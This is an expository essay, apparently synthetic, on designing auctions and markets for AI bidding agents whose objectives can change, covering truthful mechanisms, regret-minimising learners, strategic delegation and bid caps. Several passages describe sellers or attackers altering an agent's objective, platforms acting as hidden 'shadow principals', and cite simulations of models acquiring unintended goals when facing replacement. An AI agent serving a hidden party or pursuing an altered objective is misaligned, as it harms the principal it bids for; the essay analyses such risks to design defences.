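# Designing auctions and markets for AI agents whose objectives can change

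## How auction rules assume participants behave, and what AI agents change

An auction uses bids to decide who receives something and what they pay for it. Economists treat auctions as one kind of *mechanism*, a set of rules that turns participants' reports or bids into an allocation and payments. Mechanism design is the field that studies such rules. It starts with a desired outcome, such as an item going to whoever values it most, and looks for rules that will produce that outcome when participants pursue their own interests. Novikov's survey of the field, *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), traces it to papers that the economist Leonid Hurwicz published between 1960 and 1973.

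Most auction theory assumes that participants know what they want and that what they want doesn't change. This assumption fits a person bidding for a painting reasonably well, but it fits less well when software does the bidding. The *principal* is the person or firm the software acts for, the *agent* is the software, and the agent's *objective* is whatever it actually tries to maximise. The principal supplies part of that objective by typing in a value or an instruction, and training shapes the rest. Sellers and platforms may also influence the objective, and a model update may replace it. An auction that serves the agents' objectives very well can therefore still serve their principals badly.

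### The basic auction formats

A participant's *private value* is the most it would pay for the item, which it knows and the others do not. A winner gains its value minus the price, and a loser gains nothing. *Welfare* is the total value that the principals obtain from the allocation. It leaves out payments because the seller receives whatever the buyer pays. *Revenue* is what the seller collects. An *equilibrium* (or Nash equilibrium) is a set of strategies, one for each participant, in which no participant would gain by changing only its own.

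In a *first-price auction*, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. A bidder that bids its full value gains nothing even if it wins, so bidders bid below their values, by an amount that depends on what they expect their rivals to do. If two bidders draw their values at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, in equilibrium each bids half its value. If instead everybody knows the values, say 10 and 7, the bidder with the lower value bids about 7 and the other bids just above that.

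In a *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. It is a *truthful mechanism*, meaning that a bidder does best by reporting its real value whatever the others do. The rule is attractive because bidders don't need to predict how their rivals will bid. In the random-value example, both formats bring the seller one third on average. More generally, the standard auctions yield equal expected revenue when the bidders are alike.

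The *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism*, which three economists developed between 1961 and 1973, extends the idea to several items. Participants report what each possible allocation is worth to them, the mechanism picks the allocation with the highest total, and each participant pays the amount by which its presence reduces the total value the others receive. With a single item, this gives the second-price rule. For example, three bidders might compete for two advertising slots. The first wants both slots together and values the pair at 10, the second values the first slot at 6, and the third values the second slot at 7. The best allocation gives one slot each to the second and third bidders, for a total of 13. Without the second bidder, the others could have had 10, and with it they have 7, so it pays 3. The third bidder pays 4 by the same calculation. The seller therefore collects 7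 although the losing bidder offered 10, which is a known weakness of the mechanism.

### Why truthful bidding is best in a second-price auction

Let v be a bidder's value and m the highest bid among its rivals. The bidder wins if it bids more than m, and if it wins it pays m.

- If m is below v, winning brings a gain of v − m, and a bid of v wins.
- If m is above v, winning would bring a loss of m − v, and a bid of v avoids it.
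- If m equals v, the bidder gains nothing either way.

So no other bid does better than v. The bidder's own bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays, so it has no reason to bid below v. VCG payments work the same way. Each participant's gain equals the total value of the allocation, counting its own real value and the others' reported values, minus an amount it cannot affect. The participant therefore does best when the mechanism maximises that total, which the mechanism does if the participant reports honestly.

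Novikov states the general condition. Write θᵢ for participant i's private information, θᵢ′ for any false report, θ₋ᵢ for the others' reports, F for the rule that turns reports into an outcome, and uᵢ for the participant's gain. A mechanism is truthful if, for every participant and every combination of reports,

uᵢ(F(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(F(θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ).

In this inequality, θᵢ is the bidder's report on the left side, and on both sides it also represents the preferences used to judge the outcome. This is harmless when a human bids directly, but when an AI agent bids for a principal, those preferences are the agent's objective, and the inequality contains no term for the principal.

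Designers concentrate on truthful mechanisms partly because of the *revelation principle*. Suppose participants in some mechanism have strategies that are best whatever the others do. A designer can then build a second mechanism in which participants report their values and the mechanism plays those strategies for them. Honest reporting gives the same outcome as the original. (Many truthful mechanisms depend on payments. Without payments, and with three or more possible outcomes and no limits on preferences, hardly any rules are truthful, by the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem.) The principle guarantees that honest reporting is an equilibrium of the new mechanism, but there may be others, and a learning algorithm may settle on one of them.

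### An altered agent in a truthful auction

Suppose principal A values an item at 10 and principal B values it at 7, and each has an agent in a second-price auction. If both agents bid their principals' values, A wins and pays 7. Now suppose a misleading product description, a careless update or a deliberate attack makes B's agent act as if the item were worth 12. The agent bids 12, so B wins and pays 10 for an item it values at 7. Welfare falls from 10 to 7 because the item goes to the principal who values it less.

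| | A's gain | B's gain | Seller's revenue | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents bid their principals' values | 3 | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| B's agent acts as if the item were worth 12 | 0 | −3 | 10 | 7 |
| The same altered agent, with an outside cap of 7 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 10 |

The truthfulness proof still holds, because it applies to whatever objective the agent has when it bids. An agent whose objective values the item at 12 does best by bidding 12, and by that objective it has gained 2. The auctioneer cannot screen out the bid, because a bidder who really valued the item at 12 would submit the same number. A first-price rule would not help if the agents knew each other's apparent values, since B's agent would bid slightly more than 10, win, and pay about the same price. The seller collects 3 more than before, so a seller who can influence buyers' agents has a motive to do so.

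A limit outside the agent does help. Suppose B's payment account, or a small program between the agent and the auction, lowers any bid above 7 to 7. The altered agent still bids 12, but the auction receives 7, and A wins at a price of 7 as in the first case. The price in a second-price auction never exceeds the winner's bid, so a principal whose bids are capped at its value cannot pay more than that, whatever has happened to its agent. The cap has to be outside the agent because whatever altered the objective could also alter a limit written into the agent's instructions.

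The cap's protection depends on its level. With a cap of 9, B would lose the auction but no money, and A would pay 9 instead of 7. With a cap of 11, B would win the auction and lose 3, exactly as with no cap. No cap guards against a downward alteration. If A's agent started acting as if the item were worth 5, B would win at a price of 5, A would forgo its gain of 3, and welfare would again be 7. A cap of 7 is also right only while B's value is 7, because if that value really rose to 12, the cap would block a worthwhile purchase.

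### How learning agents choose their bids

So far the agents have bid the value their objectives place on an item. Many real auctions are not truthful, and a good bid in them depends on how rivals bid. Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) point out in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* that finding an equilibrium requires accurate beliefs about the other bidders and a lot of computation, and that bidders may instead learn over time what to bid. Such an agent tries different bids, records the results and shifts towards those that have worked well.

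The usual measure of such learning is *regret*: how much more the agent would have earned by using the best single fixed bid throughout. If uₜ(b) is what bid b would have earned in round t, and bₜ is the bid that the agent made, then after T rounds

Regret(T) = maxᵦ Σₜ uₜ(b) − Σₜ uₜ(bₜ), where the maximum runs over all bids b.

An agent bids 8 in each of three first-price auctions for an item worth 10, while its rival bids 5, 5 and 7. The agent wins all three and earns 6. Bidding 6 each time would have won only the first two auctions but earned 8, so the agent's regret is 2, or two thirds per auction. A *regret-minimising agent* has an average regret that goes to zero as the number of rounds grows.

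*Multiplicative weights* is a standard way to achieve this. The agent gives every possible bid a weight of 1 and picks bids at random, in proportion to their weights. After each round it multiplies the weight w of each bid by a factor that depends on the cost c, between 0 and 1, which that bid would have incurred:

w ← w(1 − εc).

The small number ε sets how fast the agent learns. With ε at 0.1, a bid that costs 1 every round has, after 50 rounds, about a fifteenth of the weight of a bid that costs 0.5. *Minimax Theorem via No-Regret Learning*, lecture notes by Zhao and de Raaij (2026), calls the method randomized weighted majority and states that, for a suitable ε, expected regret over T rounds with n possible actions is at most 2√(T ln n). With 100 possible bids, this bound is about 0.04 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.004 after a million. It holds even if an adversary picks the costs.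 The algorithm has to choose at random, because an adversary who can predict a deterministic algorithm can keep its average regret at one half or more. A learning agent's bids may therefore be somewhat irregular even when it is working correctly.

Low regret guarantees neither competitive prices nor honest reporting. When every participant minimises regret, their joint bids approach a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a pattern of play in which nobody would gain by switching to one fixed action. Many patterns meet that condition, including some with low prices. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) gives an example for a first-price auction between two bidders who both value the item at 1. They always bid the same amount as each other, which is 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73, each a quarter of the time. Each bidder earns about 0.271 per auction, and no fixed bid against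 that pattern earns more than 0.27, so neither has any regret. The average price is about 0.46, whereas in an ordinary equilibrium it would be close to 1. Kolumbus and Nisan also show that under some payment rules users gain by giving their own learning agents a false value.

Predicting agents' behavior in more detail requires knowing more about their algorithm. Braverman and colleagues define a *mean-based* agent as one that rarely plays an action whose past average is clearly worse than another's. Let σᵢ be the total that action i would have earned so far. If σᵢ is more than γT below the total for some other action, the agent picks i with probability at most γ, where γ shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds T grows. For example, if T is 10,000 and γ is 0.01, the agent picks a bid that trails another by more than 100 with probability at most 1%. Multiplicative weights has this property,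 and so do common versions of EXP3, a related algorithm that uses only the result of the bid it made.

Agents that rely on past averages can be slow to respond when values change. Suppose a seller offers an item at a price of 8 in every round, and a mean-based agent chooses whether to buy. For 1,000 rounds the item is worth 10 to the principal, so each purchase earns 2. Then its value drops to 7, and each purchase loses 1. Because buying has already earned 2,000 in total, the agent keeps buying at a loss for roughly 2,000 more rounds, until that gain is gone. Its regret is then close to zero, because it has earned about as much as it would have by always buying or never buying, even though it would have kept the 2,000 if it had stopped when the value dropped.

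The same paper by Braverman and colleagues contains a partial remedy. Their buyer's value can change from round to round, and the buyer sees it before bidding. They measure the buyer's regret against the best rule that assigns a bid to each value, rather than against the best single bid, as in the simple definition. An agent that learns this way can keep separate records for a value of 10 and a value of 7, so purchases made at the old value do not count in favour of buying at the new one, but this works only if somebody tells the agent that its value has changed.

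*Q-learning* handles the past differently. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, study a simple version in which the agent keeps one number for each possible bid, its current estimate of what that bid will earn now and later. Most of the time the agent makes the bid with the highest estimate, and occasionally it experiments with another. In the standard form of the algorithm, after bidding b and earning a profit π, the agent updates its estimate Q(b) by

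Q(b) ← (1 − α)Q(b) + α(π + δ max Q).

Here α is the weight on the newest result, δ is the weight on future earnings, and max Q is the highest of the current estimates. Older results count for less with each update. In the example with the price of 8, if α is 0.1 and future earnings are ignored, the estimate for buying starts at 2 and drops below zero after 11 loss-making purchases, compared with about 2,000 for the mean-based agent. But a short run of unusual or deliberately arranged results shifts the estimate just as quickly.

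### Where such agents already trade

Online advertising is the clearest case. An auction for an advertising slot takes a fraction of a second, and one advertiser may take part in thousands a day. Banchio and Skrzypacz report that by 2022 advertisers commonly relied on bidding tools supplied by the auctioneer, bought from outside firms, or built in-house. Braverman and colleagues cite an analysis of Microsoft's search engine Bing as evidence that real bidders learn roughly as the theory describes. The analysis found that for most bidders there is some value per click at which their bidding shows no regret. The analysts inferred that value from the bids, so the finding can't show whether it was the value the advertiser had in mind.

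There is less evidence outside advertising. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic analysis of AI agents in digital markets, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues write that agents already shop, negotiate and search for products, though imperfectly. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, expect agents that trade with one another to form a new economic layer. They point to new standards, Agent2Agent and the Model Context Protocol, that let agents communicate with each other and with other software. They describe a hypothetical case in which personal assistants bid against each other for a holiday booking and one accepts payment to give way. They also cite early negotiation experiments in which the more capable assistant tended to get the better deal for its user.

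These newer agents can have the wrong objective before anyone tampers with it. A human bidder in the textbook auction already has a value for the item, but a shopping agent has to infer one from what its principal says. Shahidi and colleagues note that this can fail because people cannot fully state their preferences or because agents misread what people do state. They also expect the incentive to exploit agents' decision rules to grow as agents handle more trade. Tomašev and colleagues list susceptibility to adversarial manipulation among the known flaws of existing agents.

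An agent's supplier may have the best opportunity to influence it. Kolumbus and Nisan note that in advertising, the platform that designs the auction often also provides the software that bids for the advertiser. If that software served the auctioneer instead, they would expect another company to offer the advertiser something better. This competition would work only if advertisers could tell from their results that the agent was no longer pursuing their objective.

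## Stating whose objective can change and what must survive

When an agent that used to bid 7 starts bidding 12, its principal may want the item more, may have a strategic reason to exaggerate, or may not know that the agent has changed. The right response differs in each case, so a designer should begin by writing down which changes to expect, who would cause them, and which properties of the outcome must hold despite them.

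### Five sources of change

Principals themselves change their agents' instructions, often because their needs have changed, and in those cases the market should act on the new instructions. But a principal may also give its agent a value other than its true one because it expects to do better that way. A platform that hosts the agent can read the instructions but cannot observe the principal's true value.

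An agent's own learning can change its behavior without any new instruction, and the change may benefit no one. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that language-model agents can also acquire goals in training that nobody gave them. Some of the evidence they cite comes from simulations in which a model faced replacement, a different setting from a market. They also say that the delegating party cannot see the text the agent is working from or the computation inside the model, and often cannot see its reasoning. The operator of an outside marketplace usually sees only bids and purchases, so it may mistake learning for a gradual change in the principal's value.

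A counterparty, such as a seller, can mislead an agent or change the payoffs of its actions. *Game Manipulators* (Ramírez, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the second method, in which the victim's objective stays the same. Players A and B would each earn 10 in the ordinary equilibrium of a game. A demands a fee of 3 and commits to paying B 2 whenever B chooses a certain action if B refuses. After a refusal, the promised 2 would make that action B's best choice, A would respond, and B would end up with 6. Paying the fee leaves B with 7, so B pays, and A earns 13. A designer can detect this if the offers pass through the market, but not if the parties make them elsewhere. The scheme is also less reliable against learning agents, which did not settle on the predicted outcome in some simulations.

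The platform or model provider has more direct access. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms and advertisers whose interests an agent serves while its user believes it serves only the user. Stocker and Lehr expect some advertising money to move from websites to AI developers as agents replace human visitors, which would open a new channel for hidden influence. Their essay is conceptual and doesn't measure how common such influence is. A designer that is also the provider can inspect the agents, but it has a stake in what they do. An independent designer can compare what agents from different providers buy when given the same task.

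Finally, a provider may update or replace the model, which can change the bidding of every agent built on it at once, even if nobody intends this. If the provider announces updates, a designer can record version numbers and repeat its tests after each one.

### When a principal gains by distorting its own agent

Economists showed in the 1980s that a principal can do better with an agent whose objective differs from its own when rivals respond to the agent. Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm*, gives the example of a monopolist facing a possible entrant. Entry is profitable only if the monopolist doesn't fight it, and once the rival has entered, the monopolist earns more by accommodating it than by fighting. A profit-maximising manager would therefore accommodate, so the rival would enter. A manager known to enjoy fighting would keep the rival out, and the monopolist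 would earn more.

Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, work this out for firms that compete by choosing how much to produce (Cournot competition). Each owner picks a contract for its manager, and the managers then choose outputs knowing both contracts. Each contract rewards profit with weight α and sales revenue with weight 1 − α. A manager paid this way behaves as if the unit cost c were αc. If the real cost is 10 and α is 0.7, the manager acts as if the cost were 7.

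In a simple example, two firms have the same unit cost, and the market price falls by 1 for each unit either firm produces. At zero output, the price exceeds the cost by 12, so with outputs q₁ and q₂ the profit on each unit is 12 − q₁ − q₂. If both managers maximise profit, the first produces (12 − q₂)/2 and the second produces (12 − q₁)/2, so both produce 4. If the first manager instead acts as if the cost were 3 lower, it produces (15 − q₂)/2. The second manager expects this and cuts back, so the outputs become 6 and 3.

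| | Outputs | Price minus real cost | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both managers maximise profit | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 |
| Only the first acts as if the cost were 3 lower | 6 and 3 | 3 | 18 and 9 |
| Both owners choose their distortions optimally | 4.8 and 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52 and 11.52 |

To find the best distortion, let d₁ and d₂ be the amounts by which the two managers underestimate the cost. Solving for the outputs gives the first firm a profit of

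(12 − d₁ − d₂)(12 + 2d₁ − d₂)/9,

which is highest when d₁ = 3 − d₂/4. If the other owner is honest, the best distortion is 3. If both owners follow the formula, each picks 2.4 and earns 11.52. They would both prefer to return to honest delegation, but an owner that did so alone would earn only 10.24. Their customers benefit, because output is higher and the price is lower.

The gain depends on the rival knowing about the distortion. If the first manager secretly acts as if the cost were 3 lower, and the second still produces 4, the first produces 5.5 and its owner earns 13.75 instead of 16. Fershtman and Judd assume that managers know each other's contracts, and suggest that managers would learn them through repeated play anyway. A rule requiring principals to publish their agents' objectives could therefore encourage distortion, because publishing a distorted objective lets a principal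 commit to it.

The direction of the distortion depends on how firms compete. When firms sell different products and compete on price, Fershtman and Judd find that owners want managers to give less weight to sales, so managers charge more and rivals follow. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, also finds that delegation moves quantity competition towards the competitive outcome and price competition towards the collusive one. In Fershtman and Judd's model, the distortion disappears as the number of firms grows and shrinks when costs are uncertain and vary independently between firms.

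Evidence that human managers' pay follows this pattern is weak. *Executive compensation in oligopolies* (2000) tested the predictions on pay data and failed to confirm them. But owners rewrite managers' contracts infrequently, whereas a principal can change a software agent's stated value in seconds. In auctions, the corresponding game is the meta-game, in which each principal decides what to tell its own agent.

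### Which guarantee to ask for

After listing the possible changes, the designer has to say what should still hold when they happen. Each requirement should be specific enough to test, unlike "the auction should be robust." For example, the designer might require that no principal pays more than a limit it set in advance, even if a seller has influenced its agent, or that an honest bidder never loses money because someone else's agent was altered. The designer could also require the right outcome when up to a given number of agents behave arbitrarily, which economists call fault-tolerant implementation.

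Mechanism design has three standard guarantees about honest reporting, which differ in what they assume about the other participants. A *Bayesian* guarantee makes honesty best on average if a participant has correct beliefs about the others' values and the others report honestly. An *ex post equilibrium* makes honesty best whatever the others' private information turns out to be, as long as they report it honestly. *Dominant strategies* make honesty best whatever the others report, as in a second-price auction with private values.

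A Bayesian guarantee is the most exposed to model updates. If many agents share a model and an update makes them all bid higher, beliefs based on last month's bids are wrong for everybody. Chung and Ely (2007), in *Foundations of Dominant-Strategy Mechanisms*, discuss an older form of this problem, the economist Robert Wilson's criticism that game theory assumes too much shared knowledge. They note that an auctioneer who uses a dominant-strategy mechanism gets the same expected revenue whatever the bidders believe about one another, while a Bayesian mechanism may do badly if its assumptions are false. An auctioneer who cares most about the worst case may therefore prefer a dominant-strategy mechanism. Similarly, Zhou (2025) finds that for votes between two alternatives without payments, dominant-strategy rules, in particular generalised forms of majority voting, are robustly optimal if the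 designer is unsure what voters believe about each other.

Bergemann and Morris (2005), in *Robust mechanism design*, ask what a mechanism needs in order to work under every possible set of beliefs. In many settings, it needs an ex post equilibrium. These include any setting where the designer wants one specified outcome for each combination of private information, and settings with money where payments are unrestricted. In some settings where payments must balance, so that no money enters or leaves the group, a goal can be achievable under all beliefs without an ex post equilibrium. A designer who insisted on one could reject such a goal.

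Bergemann and Morris also show that with private values, ex post and dominant-strategy guarantees coincide. Any false report by a rival is one that an honest rival with a different value would make, so if truthful reporting is an agent's best choice whenever rivals are honest, it is also the best choice when they lie.

The difference matters when one participant's information affects what the item is worth to another. Suppose two agents want a data set, and each estimates its quality. The data set is worth an agent's own estimate plus half of the other's. The agent reporting the higher estimate wins and pays 1.5 times the lower report. With honest reports of 10 and 6, the winner pays 9 for something worth 13. Honesty is an ex post equilibrium because an agent that beats an honest rival gains its own estimate minus the rival's, which is positive only when its own is higher. But if somebody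 has altered the second agent so that it reports 9.5 when its estimate is 6, the first agent pays 14.25 and loses 1.25. Chung and Ely (2019) note in *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* that auctions of this kind can preserve honesty and efficiency but usually don't give bidders dominant strategies. An honest bidder can't lose this way in an ordinary second-price auction with private values.

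When other agents may be compromised, a designer should usually prefer dominant strategies if they are available. Requiring them narrows the choice of rules and can reduce revenue, as in the VCG example with two advertising slots. All three guarantees, like the truthfulness proof for the second-price auction, fail to protect a principal whose own agent has the wrong objective.

### Honesty between a principal and its agent

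Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, asks when a principal does best by describing itself honestly to its own agent. He treats the agent as a fixed rule π that turns a reported value into a bid. The reachable bids are those that some report would produce. If U(b) is the principal's expected gain from bid b at its real value v, the agent's *within-range regret* is

W(v) = max U(b) − U(π(v)), where the maximum runs over reachable bids.

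Dube's first theorem is that W(v) equals the most a principal can gain by misreporting to its agent. The proof is short because choosing a report amounts to choosing a reachable bid. He presents the identity as a generalisation of what Kolumbus and Nisan found for learning agents in auctions. In practice, it gives a designer something to measure.

Suppose the principal values an item at 200 in a first-price auction, and the rival's bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300. A bid of b earns (200 − b)b/300 on average, so the best bid is 100, which earns 33.3. If the agent bids the full reported value, an honest report earns nothing and the principal should report 100, so within-range regret is 33.3. If the agent bids half the reported value, an honest report is best and regret is zero. Regret is also zero if the agent always bids 10, because the report doesn't affect the bid, but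 that agent earns only 6.3. Low regret therefore shows that the principal has little to gain by lying, but not that the agent bids well.

The *delegation trilemma* concerns guardrails, such as bid caps, that limit what an agent can do. A guardrail cannot have all three of these properties:

- It is binding, meaning that an honest report no longer produces the principal's best reachable bid.
- It is truthful, meaning that an honest report is still the principal's best report.
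- It preserves capability, meaning that some report still produces that best bid.

If the best bid is still reachable but an honest report doesn't produce it, some other report does, so the principal gains by lying. For example, the agent that bids half the reported value bids 100 when the principal honestly reports 200. A soft cap that leaves bids up to 40 alone and removes 60% of any excess lowers that bid to 64, which earns the principal 29.0. By reporting 380 instead, the principal restores the bid to 100 and earns 4.3 more. A hard cap of 40 removes the reason to lie, but the principal then earns only 21.3. A hard cap of 150 changes nothing when the principal reports honestly.

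The outside cap of 7 that protected principal B earlier is compatible with the trilemma. The trilemma concerns "binding" guardrails, which here means those that move an agent away from what its principal wants, and 7 was the right bid for B. A guardrail that corrects an agent's mistake can therefore preserve both honesty and capability.

Both results assume that the platform runs the published rules and that each agent follows a fixed rule. They also assume that the other agents behave as they would under honest reports. Neither result assumes that the agent is loyal. The trilemma also requires a single best reachable bid and a guardrail that only removes options.

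Within-range regret is measured with the other agents held fixed, so it excludes strategic delegation. In the Cournot example, an honest manager's output of 4 is the best response to the rival's 4, so its within-range regret is zero. But its owner can raise profit from 16 to 18 by distorting the manager's objective, because the rival reacts. Zero within-range regret therefore rules out gains from misreporting against fixed opponents, but not gains from changing how opponents behave. Dube leaves open whether a market in which every principal inflates its reports would be in equilibrium.

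In July 2026, he also tested 25 language models from five providers as bidders in the same auction. He applied the soft cap to their bids without telling them. Averaged over five possible values, honest reporting was suboptimal with every model, and the best reports exaggerated the value by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8. This was largely predictable from the cap, since 17 of the models simply bid half the reported value, up to a ceiling of 300. The test provides little evidence about the safety training of real models, because Dube imposed the cap himself.

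In a smaller comparison, Dube gave five of the models a menu of four permitted bids, including the best one, and asked each to choose. Four chose the best bid, so their principals no longer had a reason to exaggerate. When he instead told the models the formula for the soft cap, two adjusted for it roughly correctly and three overcorrected. A platform that has to restrict bids may therefore do better to offer the agent a list of permitted bids than to alter the agent's bid afterwards.

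Measurements like these apply to one version of an agent. Dube proposes labeling each measurement with a version identifier and measuring again once the agents have changed by more than a set amount. If an update moves no agent's bid by more than Δ, and a participant's payoff changes by at most L for each unit of change in any bid, then with n agents the possible gain from misreporting rises by at most 2LnΔ. With ten agents, an L of 1 and a Δ of 0.01, the increase is at most 0.2. The condition on payoffs is hard to meet in an auction, because a tiny change in a bid can change the winner. The designer also has to know that an update occurred, but most of the model names in Dube's test were aliases, and a provider could change the model behind an alias without notice.

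## Choosing a payment rule when users tell learning agents what an item is worth

An advertiser's agent may meet the same few rivals in thousands of auctions a day, and all of these agents may be learning. Within-range regret, the previous section's measure of honesty, leaves out how the other agents respond because it holds them fixed. Kolumbus and Nisan's auction paper includes those responses, and their companion paper, *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), gives the general theory. They find that principals can gain by lying to their agents in a second-price auction, even though honest bidding is a dominant strategy there, and that principals usually do best to tell their agents the truth in a first-price auction, even though honest bidding there earns a bidder nothing.

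### The game between principals

In the meta-game, principal i has a true value sᵢ and reports a value pᵢ to its agent. The agents then play T rounds, and each tries to maximise its gain as calculated from the reported value. The principal cares about the average gain calculated from its true value:

Uᵢ(sᵢ, p₁, …, pₙ) = (1/T) Σₜ uᵢ(sᵢ, aₜ),

where aₜ lists what all the agents did in round t. Every principal's report appears in the formula because every report affects how the agents play. Kolumbus and Nisan call the meta-game *manipulation-free* if honest reporting by everyone is a Nash equilibrium.

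A user may gain by giving a regret-minimising agent a false objective. Such an agent does about as well as any fixed action would have done against its rivals' actual play, but that play depends partly on what the agent itself did. An agent given its user's true objective never accepts a loss now to change how its rivals behave later, but a false objective can make it do so.

In Fershtman and Judd's model, owners do the same with their managers, but gain only if the rival manager knows about the distorted contract. Learning agents don't need to know each other's objectives, because they respond to what their rivals do. In the companion paper's Cournot example, a principal gains by understating its cost to its learning agent, but if both principals do this, both lose, as in the model with managers. Keeping agents' objectives secret therefore doesn't prevent this kind of distortion.

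A principal can gain by misreporting even when it has a dominant strategy. In another example, one principal has a dominant strategy and earns 2 when both principals are honest. If it overstates one of the payoffs of its other strategy, its agent starts to mix the two strategies, the opponent's agent adapts, and the principal's average gain can rise to almost 3.5. The same can happen in a second-price auction.

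### Second-price auctions

Kolumbus and Nisan consider two agents that use multiplicative weights and never bid above the value they were given. The reported values are v and w, with v the higher, and bids are multiples of a small step such as one cent. They prove that in the long run:

- the agent with the higher report spreads its bids evenly over the range from just above w to v;
- the agent with the lower report continues to make every possible bid from 0 to w, with higher bids at least as likely as lower ones.

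The first agent therefore always wins, and on average it pays strictly less than w.

Suppose the first agent's report is 1, the second agent's is 0.5, and bids are in whole cents. The second agent starts with 51 equally likely bids, from 0 to 0.50. Bidding 0.50 never does worse than any other bid, so its probability never falls below 1/51. The first agent therefore sometimes loses when it bids 0.50 or less, while a bid of 0.51 always wins at a profit, so it soon stops making the lower bids. The second agent then loses every auction whatever it bids, so all its bids earn zero and their relative weights stop changing. It has had too few useful results to learn that 0.50 is a better bid than 0.20.

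In their simulations with these values, the average price was about 0.27, compared with 0.50 if both agents had bid honestly, so the seller lost nearly half its revenue. The result was similar with *follow the perturbed leader*, an algorithm that adds random noise to each bid's total past payoff and picks the bid with the highest sum. Giving less weight to old results in that algorithm did not solve the problem.

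Suppose a principal values the item at 0.4 and its rival reports 0.5. If the principal reports honestly, its agent always loses. If it reports 1, its agent plays exactly as in the simulation, wins every auction after a short learning phase, and pays about 0.27. The principal gains about 0.13 per auction, and welfare falls from 0.5 to 0.4. A report above 1 would help the principal slightly more, because its agent would make fewer low bids at the start, so the rival's agent would win less often and learn less.

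The rival can't profitably retaliate by reporting more than 1. It would win, but it would pay on average at least half the losing report, or 0.5, which is all the item is worth to the rival. A principal with the lower value can therefore keep winning. More generally, a very high report is profitable as long as the rival's report is less than about twice the principal's true value. The loser is indifferent among all losing reports, so the meta-game has many equilibria, and Kolumbus and Nisan do not try to predict the seller's revenue.

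Competition between agent suppliers is unlikely to fix this. When reports are honest, the losing principal would lose even with a better agent, so it has little reason to pay for one. The seller does have a reason to act, and if it supplies the agents, it could start each one with most of its weight on the reported value. A losing agent's weights hardly change, so the price would stay close to the second-highest report.

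### First-price auctions

Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if any two mean-based regret-minimising agents compete in first-price auctions and the long-run distribution of their bids converges, the agent with the higher report wins almost every auction and pays close to the lower report. For example, with reports of 1 and 0.5 and bids in cents, the agent with the higher report bids between 0.48 and 0.51 and outbids its rival in at least about 96% of auctions.

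In a first-price auction, by contrast, the winner pays its own bid, so it has a reason to try lower ones. Whenever it bids well below 0.50, the other agent can win at a profit, so both agents keep getting useful results.

The proof relies on mean-based agents abandoning inferior bids. If one bid never does better than another against the bids the rival still makes, and sometimes does worse, the agent eventually stops using it. Suppose the lowest bids still in use were well below 0.50. If both agents had the same lowest bid, either would do better by raising it a cent. If one agent's lowest bid were below the other's, that lower bid would always lose and earn nothing, so the agent would drop it for any bid that sometimes made a profit. In both cases an agent would abandon its lowest bid, so only bids close to 0.50 can remain in use.

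To users, the outcome looks like that of an ordinary second-price auction, so telling their agents an item's true value is a dominant strategy in the meta-game, apart from small gains from misreporting that vanish over time.

| | Average price with reports of 1 and 0.5 | Gain for a principal with value 0.4 that reports 0.4 against 0.5 | Gain if it reports 1 instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | 0.27 | 0 | 0.13 |
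| First-price | about 0.50 | 0 | about −0.10 |

The last column also applies if a seller or a faulty update, rather than the principal, raises the agent's value to 1. The principal then loses 0.10 in each first-price auction but gains in the second-price auction, at the expense of its rival and the seller. A rule that encourages honest reporting may therefore leave principals more exposed to errors in their own agents.

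The condition that bids settle down does not always hold. *Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2021) shows that convergence depends on how many bidders share the highest value. With three or more, mean-based agents almost surely reach an equilibrium. With two, the share of rounds in which they play an equilibrium approaches 1, although their bidding strategies may keep changing. With only one, which is the usual case, they may not converge in either sense. Kolumbus and Nisan's simulations converged for every algorithm they tried, and they conjecture that the condition is unnecessary for multiplicative weights.

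The theorem also requires agents to be mean-based. Two agents of another kind could reach the low-price pattern described in the first section, in which they always make equal bids. Each would follow an agreed schedule of bids and switch to ordinary learning if the other deviated. Both would still be regret-minimising. Feldman, Lucier and Nisan (2016), in *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions*, calculate that when no bidder bids above its value, such patterns can lower revenue to as low as 26% of the second-highest value, and welfare to as low as 81% of the highest value.

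They also show that these losses can't occur in a *correlated equilibrium*, which imposes the stricter condition that no bidder can gain by replacing one particular bid with another whenever it would have made the first. Some algorithms minimise regret in this stricter sense, and they lead to the second-price outcome even if they aren't mean-based. A designer that certifies agents could therefore require low regret in this sense.

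### When losing agents get more to learn from

*Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2020) reaches the opposite conclusion about second-price auctions. In its model, mean-based agents learn with high probability to bid their full values, both for a single item and in a VCG auction for several advertising slots. In a first-price auction between two bidders with random values, the agents learn to bid about half their values, as in the ordinary equilibrium.

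Their model differs from Kolumbus and Nisan's in two ways. The agents bid at random for an initial period, and each bidder's value changes randomly from round to round. Both differences help a losing agent learn, because a rival sometimes bids low, either at random or because its value is low that round. An honest bid can then win where a lower one would have lost.

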